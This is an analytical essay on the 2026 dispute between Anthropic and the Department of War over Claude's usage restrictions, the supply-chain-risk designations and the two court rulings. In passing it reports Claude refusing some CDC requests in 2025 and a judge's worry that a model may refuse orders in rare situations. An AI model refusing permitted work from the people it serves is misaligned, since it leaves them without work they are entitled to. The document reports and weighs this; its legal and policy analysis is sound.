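*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the negotiations in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department cleared the company for classified work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

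In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, argued about this by email and traded draft contract language. Meanwhile, on January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

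Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defence systems. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

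Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help them do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

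### Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

Anthropic had a different main reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, might one day be critical to national defence. He objected that today's leading AI models aren't reliable enough to power them. This objection is about unfitness, so most of it would disappear if the models stopped making errors. A smaller part would remain, because Amodei also thought such weapons needed oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet.

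He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An AI model could combine millions of these records, which may each reveal little, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A model that made no errors would do this better. Anthropic also made a smaller argument in its emails that Claude was unfit for this use because it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

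Amodei sometimes presented both restrictions as technical. In a January 15 email he told the department that they arose "from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he wasn't second-guessing its expertise in military operations. That explanation fits the restriction on weapons well but the one on surveillance badly, because building Claude gives Anthropic no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up. In an essay he published the same month, he called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies. An official who read the email and the essay could reasonably wonder whether better test results would ever change Anthropic's position.

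### The evidence that Claude was unreliable

Amodei's statement contains no error rates and doesn't specify how reliable a model would have to be before Anthropic allowed the use. He offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but said the department had not accepted. According to Judge Lin, he explained by email that Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, and referred to Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". She doesn't quote any test results, and had little need to, because the legal questions didn't depend on how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

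Testing a model for this use would be hard. Suppose the military could tolerate one wrong target in 10,000 decisions. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 realistic cases without an error. Even then, an enemy who learned what fooled the model would change the mix of cases as soon as the fighting started. A developer may therefore be able to say truthfully that nobody has shown its model to be fit for this use, even if it can't say how often the model would fail.

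That is a good enough reason to withhold a model from a weapon that nobody supervises. But "not reliable enough" is a stronger claim than "not tested enough", and outsiders can't judge it without the evidence. Anthropic could have published the results that worried it or, if they were too sensitive to publish, shown them to independent experts with security clearances.

The department had its own knowledge of Claude. The department and the cloud companies test each new version before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests, and it can't see what the department's staff ask the model.

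The two sides may not have disagreed much about reliability. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns understandable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD. If he was right, Anthropic was refusing two uses that the department didn't want, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide whether to allow those uses if the department later wanted them.

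### The government's case

The government argued that lawful military decisions belong to officials accountable to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief.

AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, makes this argument more carefully. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says the company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

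This argument is strongest for surveillance. Amodei himself said the problem was that the law hasn't caught up with AI, and Congress can update the law. A company that fills the gap with a contract term is making a choice that voters can't reverse. Anthropic's best reply is that it had no real veto, because Hegseth had said he could go to other suppliers.

The government's other argument was that an officer who builds Claude into a planning system has to know it will work when it is needed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according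 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The telephone call is a serious problem, because nobody under missile attack should have to wait for a software company to answer the phone. But the department could have solved it by agreeing on the exceptions in advance or by using another supplier's model for that system. The other two incidents are weaker evidence. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

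Judge Lin also found that the usage limits on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, were "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. Claude's training might still have led it to refuse a prohibited request.

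That finding makes it harder to call the restrictions an operational veto. It also means they protected people less than the public argument suggested. Anthropic was in much the same position as a developer that has released its model's weights.

Both sides based their arguments on the unpredictability of AI models. Anthropic concluded that the military shouldn't let Claude choose targets, while the government concluded that it couldn't depend on a supplier it didn't trust. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is a good reason to limit what any model does in a war, but a weaker reason to exclude one company, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier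 than any other "black box" model.

### The Defense Production Act and OpenAI's agreement

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security. Amodei pointed out that this contradicted the threat to label the company a security risk, and Judge Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. The two descriptions aren't strictly incompatible, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but the government couldn't both force Anthropic to supply the military and forbid it to do so.

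The department chose exclusion, so neither court had to decide whether the act can override a developer's usage policy or force the developer to train a model without certain limits. For a developer that believes its model is unfit, compulsion would be worse than exclusion. The developer would lose less money but would have to supply something it expected to kill the wrong people. Its earlier warnings would at least help if someone sued it, since the contractor defence in Boyle requires a supplier to disclose the dangers it knows about.

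OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After the memo leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views. He added that OpenAI had later called its own announcement confusing.

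A safety layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's contractual restrictions, because only software can block a request. Whether it does in practice depends on what it blocks, who controls it and whether the department can switch it off. A competitor's angry memo is poor evidence on any of those points. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but that is weak evidence too. Their models might have been more reliable, or they might have had different safeguards or been less willing to lose the business.

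### The ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth had relied on powers under two statutes. Disputes under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, from September 2025, so the judges had few precedents.

Judge Lin heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers defence procurement. She temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. A company that openly insists on a contract term and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor doesn't fit that definition.

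The department had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

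Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael wrote his four-page risk memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, a day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation, but dropped that argument after Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach models running on the department's systems. Lin held that sanctioning Anthropic without notice or a chance to respond violated the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, because the company could easily have cleared up this mistake beforehand.

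She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking out. It couldn't, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years and no one at the department had treated them as a security risk.

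This part of the ruling protects what a developer says about its refusal more clearly than the refusal itself. If Anthropic had turned down the clause in a private email and never mentioned it again, its First Amendment claim would have been much weaker. It could still have argued that the department misread the statute and gave the company no notice. Lin also said that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and she didn't order it to buy Claude.

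### The ruling against Anthropic

The other designation came under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

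The 2018 law is broader than the one before Judge Lin. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read it as covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. The majority also wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that openly restricts what its model will do can pose a supply chain risk, however good its reasons.

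Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Lin had given more weight to the department's power to test each version and decide when to install it. Testing should catch a model that often refuses ordinary orders but is much less likely to catch one that refuses in a single rare situation, though this is true of every developer's models.

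The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the department had acted. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but thought the department had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. It held that the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections after the exclusion. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, considered the company's response and upheld its decision on June 3. As for milder measures, the majority thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without investigating every contractor's use of Claude.

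Henderson thought the law was about sabotage and deception. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should have a similar meaning. In her view, Congress hadn't meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the opposite of the position that Bot Mutiny and CCIA quote.)

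The text of the 2018 law gives each side some support. It doesn't mention an adversary, which helps the majority, but the verbs next to "manipulate" help Henderson. The majority's reading is strangely broad, though. Developers of all the major models train them to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers nearly every model the department could buy and does little to limit which supplier the secretary excludes. The majority was more comfortable with this because it thought courts should defer to the department's assessments of national security.

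Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Anthropic has therefore got rid of one designation but not the other. On October 13 it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

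### What the refusal cost

Anthropic didn't have to accept the clause, and neither court ordered it to supply Claude for the two uses. But it told Judge Lin that the full set of sanctions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least twenty times what the agreement brought in each year.

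The actual cost should be lower, because Lin set aside the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The remaining exclusion covers the department's systems and its contractors' use of Claude in them. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend this exclusion, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The government also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had lifted most of the sanctions.

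Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits because its other customers kept paying. A small company that sells one product to the military probably couldn't, though its engineers might know just as much about where the product fails. If a supplier can lose every defence customer by refusing one use, small suppliers will tend to sign the contract.

The harm a refusal causes may also depend on when the developer refuses. The government's argument about uncertainty is stronger once officers rely on a model than before they have installed it. Anthropic had stated its two restrictions from the start, and the department, not Anthropic, asked for new terms. Even so, the department had let itself become dependent on a supplier whose terms it later found unacceptable. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the switch, which reduced the danger to soldiers.

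### A right to refuse is not a duty

Neither court considered whether Anthropic had a duty to refuse. The judges had to decide how the government could respond to a refusal, which didn't require deciding whether Claude was fit to choose targets. Anthropic also didn't need to show that the law forbade it to agree. Amodei made a moral claim, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand.

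The D.C. Circuit's decision still matters for anyone who thinks developers have such a duty, because a developer's reasons for refusing don't affect the definition. A developer that refused because its professional code required it would be no safer from exclusion than one that refused on a whim. Giving only a warning is much less risky for the developer. If it tells the department that its model chose the wrong target in one test in 500, and leaves the decision to the generals, it hasn't denied the department anything. But people near the target, who will never see the warning, then depend on the generals to act on it.
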